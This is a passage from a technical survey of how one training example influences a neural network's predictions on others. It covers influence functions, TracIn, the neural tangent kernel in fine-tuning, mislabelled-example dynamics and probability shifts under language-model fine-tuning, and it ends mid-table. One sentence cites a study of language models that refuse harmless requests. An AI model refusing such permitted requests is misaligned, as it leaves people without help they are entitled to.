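Several older measures also describe how one training example affects a prediction on another, but they answer different questions. The best known is the influence function, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought to modern machine learning. It estimates how a fully trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more in the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the change in the trained parameters per unit of extra weight as

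−H⁻¹ · ∇L(x, y),

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Multiplying this by the gradient of the loss at x′ gives the change in that loss. The inverse of H accounts for how the rest of the training set would pull the parameters to a new minimum. The derivation assumes that the parameters are at a minimum and that H has an inverse, which is expensive to compute in a large network.

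The two measures can differ greatly, as they do for the linear model trained on (1, 2) and (10, 0). At its final parameters both errors are zero, so both gradients are zero and the influence function assigns each example zero influence, even though the first step on (1, 2) had a large effect on the prediction at (10, 0).

TracIn instead follows the path of training. In *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) add up the changes in the loss at x′ over all the steps that used x. Measuring every change would take a lot of computation, so the practical version computes the inner product of the loss gradients for x and x′ at a few saved checkpoints, multiplies each product by the learning rate and sums the results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a step on x lowers the loss at x′ when the inner product is positive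 and raises it when the product is negative.

The chain rule relates each term in this sum to Ren's formula, because the inner product of the two loss gradients equals G(x′)ᵀ · K · G(x). In the three-class case, if the correct class at x′ is 2, then G(x′) = (0.1, −0.3, 0.2) and the inner product is −0.102. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss at x′ therefore rises by 0.0102, which matches the fall in the log-probability of class 2. TracIn gives only this number, while Ren's formula also shows that nearly all the lost probability went to class 1.

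*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that the exact version of TracIn assumes plain SGD with one example per step, which is far too slow in practice. Using only a few checkpoints can also reduce accuracy, since the gradients change between them. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) adds that TracIn gives too much credit to outliers with very large gradients.

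Stiffness is the closest of these measures to one-step influence. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, measured how a small step on one example affects the loss on another, to study whether a network learns features that generalise. They examined how stiffness varied with class, distance between examples, learning rate and stage of training, in image classifiers and a language model. On CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into broader groups, stiffness reflected those groups. They also defined a dynamical critical length, the distance within which a step on one point influences its neighbours, which is similar to local elasticity.

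| Measure | Question | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One-step influence, Ren | How does one step on x change each class's log-probability at x′? | A small step of plain gradient descent |
| Influence function, Koh and Liang | How would the loss at x′ change if x had slightly more weight and training reached its new minimum? | Parameters at a minimum, and a Hessian with an inverse |
| TracIn, Garima and colleagues | How much did the steps on x change the loss at x′ during training? | Small steps, with checkpoints that represent the steps between them |
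| Stiffness, Fort and colleagues | Does a small step on x raise or lower the loss at x′? | A small step, and a known label at x′ |

### Batches, momentum and Adam

Real training rarely takes plain gradient steps on single examples, but the formula extends easily to batches. The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so to first order, each example in a batch of 32 contributes one thirty-second of the change it would have caused alone.

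Momentum is harder to account for because it adds part of the earlier steps to the current one. The change in predictions after a step on x then includes the effects of previous examples, and x continues to affect later steps. Ren acknowledges that the framework has no equivalent of inertia and suggests adding one.

Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, combines momentum with a separate rescaling of each parameter's step. This changes the meaning of similarity itself. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, start from earlier findings that, early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. For a network with one output f, the inner product ∇f(x′) · ∇f(x) then becomes

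∇f(x′) · sign(∇f(x)).

Two examples that are nearly independent under plain gradient descent can be strongly linked under Adam. For example, a network with two parameters might have gradients of (0.1, 3) at x and (3, 0.1) at x′. The inner product of the two gradients is 0.6, while that of the first with itself is 9.01, so a plain gradient step on x moves the prediction at x′ only about 7% as far as it moves the prediction at x. A sign-based step, which Adam approximates, moves both parameters by the same amount, so both predictions move equally far.

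The sign rule also removes the size of the prediction gap. Malladi and colleagues' formula keeps only the sign of the loss's slope, so an example the model has almost learned produces as large an update as one it gets badly wrong. Real Adam differs because it averages over past gradients, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about using the size of G to explain training with Adam. Malladi and colleagues also cite concurrent work showing that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large, for example late in training.

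### Does fine-tuning keep K fixed?

K is also known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that in an infinitely wide network with suitably random initial weights, this kernel stays constant during training, so computing K once at the start would be enough to predict all of training. A pretrained language model has finite width and its weights are not random, so how close K stays to constant during fine-tuning is an empirical question.

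Malladi and colleagues split the question into two conditions. Linearisation means the first-order formula describes the change in outputs well. Fixed features means the gradients, and therefore K, stay close to their values before fine-tuning. They tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, an early language model that fills in missing words, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class.

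The initial kernel performed comparably to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of these, fine-tuning consistently met both conditions. On SST-2, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, plain SGD with 16 examples per class reached 89.0% accuracy and the kernel reached 88.3%. On TREC, where the task is to sort questions by type, SGD reached 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%.

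How closely the kernel matched fine-tuning depended largely on the prompt. Malladi and colleagues' theory predicts kernel behaviour when the prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, because the model then has to change very little. Their prompt for TREC was only a colon, which gave the model almost no information about the task. In a comparison on six tasks, leaving out the prompt put the kernel up to 16 percentage points behind fine-tuning on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with a prompt.

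Their thresholds were also lenient. A task passed the linearisation test if the linear approximation recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. On AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic, the kernel matched fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with Adam did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best results came from a learning rate too large for the linear approximation to hold. The tests therefore support the approximation for some small and well-prompted tasks, but not for fine-tuning in general.

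In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked the kernel of two larger language models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, while fine-tuning them on financial sentiment. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The kernel's size changed, but its direction hardly did. The cosine between the initial and current kernels, each treated as one long list of numbers, stayed above 0.99.

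They also prove that training with such a kernel follows the fixed-kernel path at a varying speed, with a bounded disturbance. At a cosine of 0.99, the bound is about 14% of the largest change that the initial kernel could produce.

The largest kernel entries dominate this cosine, so a high value is better evidence that strong influences are stable than that weak ones are. Influence between different examples can therefore change while the cosine stays high. Suppose two examples each have a similarity of 1 to themselves and 0.05 to each other. If the 0.05 changes to −0.05, a step on either example goes from slightly helping the other to slightly hurting it, but the cosine between the old and new kernels is still 0.995.

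Wang and colleagues then used the initial kernel to choose 9,000 general training examples to add to 1,000 from a specialised field such as medicine or law. Average performance rose by 8.7 points for Llama and 5.1 for Qwen, compared with 0.8 and 0.9 from the specialised examples alone. This comparison overstates the kernel's value, since even randomly chosen general examples helped. But they report that their selection consistently beat random choice and other selection methods, which suggests that the initial kernel contains useful information about later training.

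Other theoretical work examines when K should stay fixed. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves a bound on how much K changes in fully connected networks, under several assumptions. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the network's width, so quadrupling the width halves it. Language models are transformers, which have a more complex structure, so this result is only indirect support for treating K as fixed in them.

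Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, point out that earlier work often simply assumed that fine-tuning stays close to the pretrained model. They enforce it by adding a penalty,

(λ/2) · ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where θ₀ are the pretrained parameters and λ sets the penalty's strength. Without the penalty, their bound on the distance from θ₀ grows in proportion to training time. With it, the bound levels off. They also bound the gap between the outputs of the real and the linearised model, although this bound still grows with time.

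Too strong a penalty for moving away from the starting point can hurt the model's performance on the new task. The proofs also assume squared error, while language models usually train with cross-entropy. The result therefore shows how to make fine-tuning more nearly linear, but it doesn't guarantee that ordinary fine-tuning is already nearly linear.

### The cost of computing K

K is small for a classifier with ten classes, but a language model has one logit for every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. *Spectral Reach* (2026) puts the number of logits in a batch at 100 million or more for models with large vocabularies and long texts. Computing K directly takes about one backward pass through the network for each logit. It also takes a lot of memory. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) calculates that the table of slopes for 1,000 examples, 100 classes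 and a model of 100 million parameters would take 40,000 gigabytes.

However, we don't need to compute K to find the effect of one particular step. The product K · G in the formula equals J(x′) · (J(x)ᵀ · G), and the part in brackets is the ordinary gradient of the loss at x. One backward pass computes this gradient, and one more pass computes how moving the parameters along it changes the logits at x′. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* multiplies in the same order to find the main directions of K without storing it. An even simpler method is to take the step, compare the log-probabilities before and after, and restore the old parameters.

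To compare many examples at once, researchers need K or an approximation to it. Wang and colleagues replace the V separate outputs with their sum, so each input requires only one gradient. They compute this gradient for only the LoRA parameters, which makes it about 0.5% of the size of the full gradient for Llama3-8B-Instruct. They then compress it with a random projection, which approximately preserves inner products.

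Summing the outputs adds unwanted terms, the inner products between gradients of different outputs. Wang and colleagues treat these terms as negligible because they found that the gradients had a similarity below 0.02. Low similarity doesn't justify the shortcut by itself, because V outputs produce V(V − 1) unwanted terms and only V wanted ones, so the unwanted terms can still dominate the sum unless they largely cancel. If the outputs are logits, the sum also tracks any shift common to all of them, even though such a shift doesn't change the probabilities.

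*Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel* (2026) combines random projection with a small synthetic dataset and compressed gradients. It reports cutting computing time and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000 on a moderately sized image classification task. For language models, *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) limits the calculation to the first token of each answer and still uses an approximation to avoid running out of GPU memory. It studies models that refuse harmless requests, where the first token often shows whether the model will refuse. For most other questions about an answer, the later tokens matter too.

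## How influence accumulates and what it says about generalisation

Suppose a network trains on N examples with SGD, one example per step. In each epoch, a training example x′ is the updating example once and an observed example N − 1 times. Summing the one-step formula over the epoch splits the change in its log-probabilities into two parts:

own influence: −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x′) · G(x′)

influence of the others: −η · Σ A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x), summed over every x other than x′

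We evaluate A, K and G at the parameters just before each step. The first part is a single term, usually a large one because an example tends to be very similar to itself. The second part is the sum of many terms, most of them small. On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, the second part has 49,999 terms, so it can outweigh the first even if each term is tiny.

During training, the network's prediction on an input outside the training set changes only through gradient steps on other examples, so generalisation depends entirely on influence between examples.

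The summed estimate is less accurate than the estimate for a single step. Each step's estimate omits terms of order η², and a fixed stretch of training takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total error is of order η. Predicting the sum in advance is harder still, because K and G change during training. Ren attributes most of the change over time to G, since the ranking of similarities stays roughly stable.

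### The zig-zag path of a mislabelled example

In *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths*, Ren, Guo and Sutherland (2022) use this split to explain how predictions change on a training example with a bad label. The prediction first moves toward the correct answer, then turns toward the bad label. They call this a zig-zag path.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from dogs, and its training data include eleven similar cat pictures, one of them mislabelled "dog". The similarity is 1 between a picture and itself and 0.3 between any two different pictures in this group, and these values stay fixed. At the start, the network gives each class a probability of 0.5, so each prediction is 0.5 away from its label. The mislabelled picture's own step pushes its prediction toward "dog" with a strength of 1 · 0.5 = 0.5. The other ten pictures' steps push it toward "cat" with a combined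 strength of 10 · 0.3 · 0.5 = 1.5, so the prediction moves toward "cat".

That movement widens the mislabelled picture's own gap, since its label is "dog", while the neighbours' gaps shrink as the network learns them. Once the neighbours' average gap is less than a third of the mislabelled picture's gap, the mislabelled picture's own push is stronger than theirs. If the steps are small, this happens when the probability of "cat" is a little over 0.6, and from then on the prediction moves toward "dog".

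The explanation requires the neighbours' labels to be right on average. Ren and colleagues consider this a reasonable expectation because similar inputs should have similar true class probabilities. The average label among an example's neighbours should therefore be close to that example's own true probabilities.

They first looked for the pattern in an artificial three-class problem, where the data come from Gaussian distributions and the true class probabilities can be calculated exactly. They define an example's base difficulty as the distance between its label and these probabilities. It is high if the example is ambiguous or if its label happens to be an unlikely class.

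On easy examples, a small network's predictions moved almost straight to the label. On an example of medium difficulty, the path bent slightly toward the true probabilities, and on a hard one it approached them before turning toward the label. The paper plots four such paths and reports that they are representative. Its score for how strongly a path zig-zags correlated closely with base difficulty.

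Most predictions were close to the true probabilities when performance on held-out data peaked, which is the best point for early stopping. By the end of training, the network had nearly memorised its labels, so its predictions on the hard examples were again far from the true probabilities.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ren and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on 50,000 photographs, after giving 1,000 of them a randomly chosen wrong label. They tracked how often the network's top prediction on these 1,000 images was the original, correct class. This rate began at about 10%, as expected from guessing among ten classes, rose to around 70% at the early stopping point, and fell to zero by epoch 400. The network therefore predicted the correct class for most of the mislabelled images before it memorised the wrong labels.

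The network's prediction for a single hard image jumped about so much from one batch to the next that its path showed no pattern. The zig-zag became visible only in a moving average of the predictions. These averaged predictions recovered more than 80% of the original labels.

These experiments track predictions and do not separate the neighbours' influence from the image's own. A zig-zag also does not require a locally elastic network, because the influence it needs, between examples that share a correct answer, can also occur in a linear model. Ren and colleagues note that Liu and colleagues (2020) had proved a similar pattern for a particular linear model trained on partly mislabelled data.

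### Filter-KD as a test of the explanation

If a network's predictions pass near the truth before it memorises its labels, those predictions should be better training targets than the labels. Knowledge distillation trains one network, the student, on the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Distillation can help even when both networks have the same design and train on the same images.

Ren and colleagues' method, Filter-KD, uses a moving average of the teacher's predictions. For each training image, it stores a list of class probabilities. Once per epoch, it replaces the list with 95% of the old values plus 5% of the teacher's current prediction. The teacher stops training when its validation accuracy peaks, and the student then learns from the stored averages. Ordinary early-stopped distillation uses the teacher's predictions at a single moment, when the prediction for a given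 image may be far from its average.

They tested the method on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, with part of the training labels randomly flipped. The test labels were clean. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on the labels | 56.95 | 53.02 | 52.02 | 30.52 |
| Early-stopped distillation | 58.61 | 53.53 | 52.99 | 36.55 |
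| Filter-KD | 59.32 | 56.43 | 55.51 | 40.81 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, Filter-KD gained about 10 points over training on the labels. Early-stopped distillation alone gained 6 points, so averaging added about 4.

On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, accuracy rose only from 95.34% to 95.63%. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 reached 78.09% without a teacher. With a larger EfficientNet as its teacher, it reached 81.16% using early-stopped distillation and 83.03% using Filter-KD.

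How the benefit of Filter-KD varies with label noise is a stronger test of the explanation than the improvement in accuracy alone. The benefit should be greatest at moderate noise, because with few wrong labels there is little to correct, and with very many, an example's neighbours no longer push its prediction toward the right label. Ren and colleagues report this pattern on CIFAR, where Filter-KD's accuracy fell back toward that of ordinary training at very high noise.

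A separate experiment supports the assumption that students trained on better targets perform better. On the artificial problem, Ren and colleagues trained networks on targets at varying distances from the true probabilities and found a rank correlation of −0.93 between this distance and test accuracy.

The results confirm that predictions from the middle of training contain useful corrections. They are weaker evidence that similar examples cause those corrections, because averaging also removes noise from any source. Ren and colleagues accept that the method may help for other reasons, especially with clean labels. A more direct test of the cause would be to remove a mislabelled image's closest neighbours from the training set and check whether its prediction still moves toward the correct label before it moves toward the wrong one.

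### From local influence to generalisation

The same reasoning extends to inputs that the network never trains on. The argument from local elasticity to generalisation has four premises:

1. A step on a training example changes predictions on similar inputs much more than on dissimilar ones.
2. On a similar input, the step raises the probability of the training example's label.
3. Similar inputs usually have the same correct answer.
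4. A new input usually has similar examples in the training set.

If all four conditions hold, the steps on examples similar to a new input together push the network's prediction for that input toward the correct answer, while steps on dissimilar examples with other answers barely interfere.

Only the first premise describes local elasticity. The second adds a direction, and the last two concern the task and the data. Nearest-neighbour classification shows why the third premise matters. The method is very local, because it copies the label of the closest training example, but it generalises well only if its measure of distance suits the task.

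The argument fails when two inputs look similar to the network but require different outputs, as with Ren's handwritten 4 and 9. Ren describes a later classification of pairs of training examples by their influence on each other. In interchangeable pairs, the two examples carry nearly the same information, so one of them is enough. In orthogonal pairs, neither example has much influence on the other. In contradictory pairs, learning either example lowers the network's confidence on the other.

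A network can generalise despite contradictory pairs. When it sees a new image of a 9, the training 9s have pushed its prediction toward "9" and the training 4s have pushed it toward "4", and it classifies the image correctly if the total push from the 9s is larger. Generalisation therefore depends on how much more similar the image is to examples that share its label than to those that don't. Local elasticity alone doesn't guarantee that the image will be more similar to the examples that share its label.

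Errors shared by similar examples are another problem. The effects of randomly flipped labels tend to cancel among an example's neighbours. But if annotators had labelled every 9 with a closed, angular loop as a 4, updates on those neighbours would all push predictions towards 4, and the network would make the same mistake on new images. The zig-zag experiments used random flips, so they show the mechanism under favourable conditions.

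### A bound from locally elastic stability

Learning theorists also connect influence to generalisation through stability. An algorithm is stable if removing one example from its training set barely changes the loss of the trained model. Stability limits the generalisation gap, the difference between the expected loss on new data and the average loss on the training data.

The best-known version, uniform stability, uses one number to bound the change in loss for every removed example and every test point. Deng, He and Su (2020), in *Toward Better Generalization Bounds with Locally Elastic Stability*, let the bound depend on the pair. An algorithm has locally elastic stability β_m if, for every training set of m examples, every removed example z′ and every test point z,

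|loss at z after training on all m examples − loss at z after training without z′| ≤ β_m(z′, z).

They also assume that β_m(z′, z) equals β(z′, z)/m, where β does not depend on m, so a single example matters less as the training set grows. Let W be the largest value of β over all pairs. For B, first average β(z′, z) over test points z, then take the largest average over removed examples z′. If M is the largest possible loss, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

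| Kind of stability | Upper bound on the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Uniform | 2W/m + (4W + M) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) |
| Locally elastic | 2B/m + 2(2B + ε + M) · √(2 ln(2/δ) / m) |

The second bound improves on the first by replacing W, the worst case over all pairs, with B, an average over test points. It holds only for large enough m, and a smaller constant ε > 0 requires more examples. Both bounds shrink toward zero as m grows.

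B can be far smaller than W. Deng and colleagues estimated both on CIFAR-10 with influence functions, using a ResNet-18 and treating every layer but the last as already trained. The worst-case sensitivity, W, was 3.05, about 150 times the average, B, which was 0.02. Removing a picture of a plane changed the loss on other planes about seven times as much as the loss on cats. When every layer but the last had random weights, W was still 43 times B. A linear model had no comparable dependence on class.

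However, a smaller B does not guarantee a smaller bound, because the new bound has larger constants. When both square roots are written in the same form, the bracket is 8B + 4ε + 4M in the new bound and 4W + M in the old one. The new bound can therefore be tighter only if W exceeds 2B + ε + ¾M. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that M is typically very large for neural networks and that applying the bound to deep learning in practice needs more work.

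The worked examples depend less on similarity than the name suggests. One uses support vector regression, an older method for predicting numbers, with a linear kernel. Its bound on β is proportional to the length of the removed input times the length of the test input, whatever the angle between them. The new bound is tighter if, for instance, at least 23 in 24 inputs are no more than a sixth as long as the longest allowed, and the method's regularisation is weak enough. This improvement comes from very long inputs being rare, and would be the same if similar inputs had no special influence on each other.

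Stability also does not show whether the influence is helpful. A model that returns the same probabilities whatever its training data is perfectly stable but has learned nothing. The bound limits how much worse the loss can be on new data than on the training data, so it supports the argument for generalisation only when the training loss is also low. The second premise depends on whether the loss rises or falls, but β bounds only the size of the change.

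### Separating the classes

*Imitating Deep Learning Dynamics via Locally Elastic Stochastic Differential Equations* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2021) models how local elasticity affects the training examples themselves. The model leaves out the network's parameters and describes each example by its features, which may be its logits or the output of a hidden layer. When the network trains on one example, the features of every other example move by an amount proportional to the first example's features, plus random noise. The factor is α if the two examples belong to the same class and β otherwise. This β is unrelated to the one in the stability bound.

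With two classes, one feature per example and very small steps, the class averages X₁ and X₂ follow

dX₁/dt = (α/2) · X₁ + (β/2) · X₂

dX₂/dt = (α/2) · X₂ + (β/2) · X₁

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

d(X₁ − X₂)/dt = ((α − β)/2) · (X₁ − X₂).

If α is greater than β, the difference between the classes grows exponentially. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.4, for example, it doubles about every seven units of time. The spread from random noise grows only with the square root of time, so the classes eventually separate completely. If α is less than or equal to β, the difference stays constant or shrinks, and the noise keeps the classes mixed however long training lasts.

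Zhang and colleagues prove that, with multiple classes and influences that change during training, the classes separate if the advantage of within-class over between-class influence fades more slowly than 1/t, where t is training time, and do not separate if it fades faster. When they simulated the logits using influences estimated from real training, the results were reasonably close to the real logits on CIFAR-10 and on a dataset of geometric shapes.

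Zhang and colleagues also derive neural collapse from the model. In neural collapse, which occurs late in training, the features of each class shrink to a single point and these points spread out symmetrically, at equal angles from one another. Local elasticity can produce this pattern, but so can other mechanisms. The review *Neural Collapse* describes a proof by Ji and colleagues (2021) that treats each example's features as free variables, so no network parameters connect one example's features to another's. Minimising cross-entropy still drives the features toward collapse, so we can't infer local elasticity from neural collapse.

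The model's simplicity also limits it. Influence depends only on class, so a 4 affects a 9 exactly as much as it affects a 0. The equations also treat training as continuous in time, and Li, Malladi and Arora (2021) point out in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)* that earlier formal justification for this covered only tiny learning rates. Most importantly, the theorem explains only how training separates the training examples and brings the training loss to zero. A network can also reach zero training loss by memorising random labels, so explaining accuracy on new data needs a further argument.

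### Accuracy before memorisation in language models

Memorisation is easier to distinguish from learning when a question has one correct answer but many valid solutions. A model that has memorised a problem copies the solution it was trained on, while one that can solve the problem may reach the same answer by other steps. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with written solutions. Several of their models answered nearly all the training problems correctly but differed widely in accuracy on new ones.

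A training problem counts as memorised when the model's perplexity on the given solution falls below a threshold. Perplexity is e to the power of the average negative log-probability per token, so it equals 1 if the model predicts every token with certainty. A problem's pre-memorisation accuracy is the highest accuracy the model has reached on it while it was still unmemorised, capped at the model's current accuracy. Accuracy here is the fraction of several sampled solutions that reach the correct final answer.

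Suppose a model's accuracy on one problem is 0.2, 0.7 and 1.0 after three epochs, and it memorises the solution in the third, so its pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.7. On another problem its accuracies are 0, 0.1 and 1.0, and it again memorises the solution in the third epoch, so its pre-memorisation accuracy is 0.1. Final training accuracy is 1.0 on both problems.

Averaged over the training set, this measure closely matched accuracy on new problems. Kang and colleagues varied the learning rate by a factor of 1,000, trained for one, three or six epochs, and used all, half or a quarter of the data. The share of variation in test accuracy that the measure explained (R²) was:

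| | GSM8K, school word problems | MATH, competition problems |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 | 0.88 |

They also tested how well it and three older measures predicted the gap between training and test accuracy, using Llama on GSM8K. The older measures were based on the variance of the gradients, the distance of the weights from their starting values and the model's confidence. The correlation was 0.98 for their measure and ranged from −0.72 to 0.59 for the older ones.

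This is not purely a forecast, because Kang and colleagues chose the memorisation threshold by trying a range of values for each combination of model and task. Adjusting one number could not by itself make so many training runs fall on the same line, but the threshold has to be chosen again for each new task.

Pre-memorisation accuracy is also informative about individual problems. Kang and colleagues started the model's solution with a harmless phrase such as "First" or "We know that", which made it depart from the given text. The model then often got problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy wrong, but usually still solved those with high accuracy. Random data collection needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same performance as collecting more data like the low-accuracy problems.

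The learning curves resemble the zig-zag path, since the model first does something more general and then copies its target, but here the target is correct, so copying it doesn't make the answer worse. Influence between examples may also explain why the measure works. Before a model memorises a problem's solution, much of its success on that problem must come from what it learned elsewhere, as it does on a test problem.

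But Kang and colleagues only tracked each problem over time. They did not measure this influence, since they never took a step on one problem to see what changed on another. Accuracy before memorisation can come from other training problems, from pretraining, or from earlier steps on the problem itself that taught the model something without making it memorise the exact wording. Retraining without the problem would separate the effect of those earlier steps from the other two sources, but it would take one training run per problem, and they designed their measure partly to avoid this.

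Grokking is an improvement in generalisation that comes only after memorisation is complete. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looks for it in the pretraining of OLMoE, an open language model, using training loss to track memorisation and benchmark scores after instruction tuning to track generalisation. Pre-memorisation accuracy would miss grokking because it ignores any gain on a problem after the model has memorised it. The measure's success in fine-tuning runs of up to six epochs therefore may not carry over to pretraining.

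## How learning one answer changes the probability of other answers

The one-step formula for a classifier describes a single softmax over a fixed list of classes. A language model generates an answer one token at a time, using a softmax for each token that depends on the tokens before it. To extend the formula to text, Ren and Sutherland treat the prompt and answer together as one input. This lets them work out how a step on one answer changes the probability of any other answer, to the same prompt or a different one.

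### From one label to a sequence

Let χ be a prompt followed by a complete answer of L tokens. The network takes χ and computes a table of logits with V rows, one per token in the vocabulary, and L columns, one per position in the answer. Column l predicts the l-th token of the answer from the prompt and the answer tokens before it. A causal mask blocks each position in the network from using later ones. Without the mask, column l could copy the token it has to predict, since χ contains the whole answer.

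Under teacher forcing, the earlier tokens come from the dataset's answer, so they stay fixed during the step. Predicting an answer of L tokens then amounts to L classification problems that share one network, each with its own softmax and prediction gap. Each prediction still depends on the earlier tokens, which the network receives as input.

Suppose the step trains on χ, and we observe another prompt and answer, χ′. To first order, the change at position m of the observed answer is

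change in log p at position m ≈ −η · A_m(χ′) · Σₗ K_{m,l}(χ′, χ) · G_l(χ),

where the sum runs over all L positions of the trained answer. A_m is the normalisation matrix at the observed position, G_l is the prediction gap at trained position l, and K_{m,l} is the product of the logit gradients at the two positions. The result is a list of V changes, one for every token that could stand at position m. The change for the observed answer as a whole is the sum, over its positions, of the entries for the tokens it actually contains. Two answers of 100 tokens each interact through 10,000 of these K matrices.

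Suppose the prompt is "Where do you live?" and each word is one token. The step trains on "I live in Leeds", and we observe "I live near York". The first two tokens and their contexts are the same in both answers, so the step also raises the probability of "I" and "live" in the observed answer. At the third position the context is still the same, but the step raises the probability of "in", which lowers that of "near" through the softmax. At the fourth, the contexts differ by one word. K probably transfers some of the increase for "Leeds" to the context "I live near", and the probability of "York" rises only if its gradients are similar enough to those of "Leeds" to outweigh the normalisation. The observed answer may therefore become more or less likely overall.

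This calculation scores a fixed wording in a fixed context, and that wording can differ greatly from what the model would write. Suppose an answer's first token has a probability of one in a million and every later token has a probability of 0.9. A step that raises only the later tokens' probabilities raises the log-probability of the answer, but the model will still almost never produce it because it will almost never write the first token. The score also leaves out the many other wordings the model could use to express the same meaning.

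Training on the model's own samples further complicates the analysis, because each step changes which answers the model samples next. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their analysis does not apply directly to RLHF with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, unless the implementation uses teacher forcing.

### Fourteen kinds of answer

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens, so nobody can track them all as Ren tracked the ten digit classes. Ren and Sutherland instead chose 14 kinds of answer that differ from the preferred answer in meaning, form or both.

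They drew 5,000 training examples from Anthropic-HH and, for a separate set of runs, another 5,000 from UltraFeedback. Both are collections of preference data, but supervised fine-tuning used only the prompts and preferred answers. They then picked 500 of the training prompts at random and prepared the following answers for each:

| Group | Kinds of answer | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to the prompt | The preferred answer, the rejected answer, and the model's own answer before fine-tuning | 3 |
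| Rewrites of the preferred and the rejected answer | One by the model itself, one by ChatGPT with the same meaning in new words, and one by ChatGPT with the same format but a new meaning | 6 |
| Fluent English that does not answer the prompt | The preferred answer to another training prompt, the preferred answer to a test prompt, and a random sentence by ChatGPT | 3 |
| Not meaningful language | The shuffled words of the preferred answer, and the shuffled words of an unrelated sentence | 2 |

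In the published example, the prompt is a question about how to get the smell of cigarettes out of a room, and the random sentence is about a purple cat dancing under the night sky.

Ren and Sutherland trained four Pythia models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and two Qwen1.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They used batches of four, so one pass through the data took 1,250 updates. Every 25 updates, they computed the log-probability of each prepared answer and averaged it over the 500 prompts.

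### Rise and fall under supervised fine-tuning

Ren and Sutherland report that the average log-probability of the preferred answers, which the model trained on directly, rose steadily from about −130 to −90. Several other kinds of answer became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, including the rejected answers, ChatGPT's rewrites of the preferred answers, the preferred answers to test prompts, and the random sentences. The shuffled words started out extremely unlikely and became even less likely throughout training.

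Ren and Sutherland explain these curves with two opposing pressures. Learning an answer puts upward pressure on the probabilities of similar answers, just as learning a 4 pulls a 9 toward the label "4". It also puts downward pressure on every other answer, because probabilities must sum to one. Even the sentence about the purple cat gets some upward pressure at first, because it is standard English. Shuffled words get almost none, so the downward pressure dominates from the start. The probabilities of the preferred answers to other training prompts kept rising because the model was also learning those answers directly.

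The probability of the preferred answers to test prompts began to fall later than that of the random sentences, according to Ren's comparison of smoothed curves across models. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to the test answers being closer to the trained answers, since both are replies to questions, while the random sentences are mostly descriptions. On their account, training therefore pulls the test answers up more strongly and for longer. But ChatGPT wrote the random sentences, whereas the test answers come from the same dataset as the trained ones, so the later fall may reflect the shared source instead of the question-and-answer form.

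These changes are small. On Anthropic-HH, the log-probability of the trained answers rose by about 40, while that of the test answers moved within a range of about 10 and that of the random sentences within a range of about 4. In a 40-token sentence, a change of 4 alters the probability of a typical token by only about 10%.

The averages can also hide what happens to individual answers. If half of the answers rose by 6 units and then stayed level, while the other half stayed level and later fell by 6, the average would rise by 3 and then fall by 3, even though no answer did both. Long answers also tend to affect the average more than short ones, because it uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

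The published fine-tuning curves cover the four Pythia models and the smaller Qwen model. Their trends agree on both datasets, though the curves for the random sentences differ slightly between the two families. The Pythia models share pretraining data and procedure, so these results are closer to two independent tests than to five.

### Why the rise turns into a fall

Ren and Sutherland attribute the turn to a shrinking prediction gap. In their account, G becomes smaller as the model learns the trained answer, so the pull on similar answers fades and the push takes over. But the same gap drives both pressures, so its shrinking cannot be the whole explanation. If every entry of G halved while A and K stayed the same, every change would halve but keep its sign.

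Suppose one position in an answer has 100 possible tokens, each with a probability of 0.01, and we train on one of them repeatedly in small steps. Let K be 1 between each token and itself, 0.5 between the trained token and one similar token, and 0 for all other pairs, and assume K stays fixed during training. The table gives the changes per unit of learning rate at the start and when the trained token has reached a probability of 0.80.

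| | Trained token | Similar token | Each of the other 98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability at the start | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
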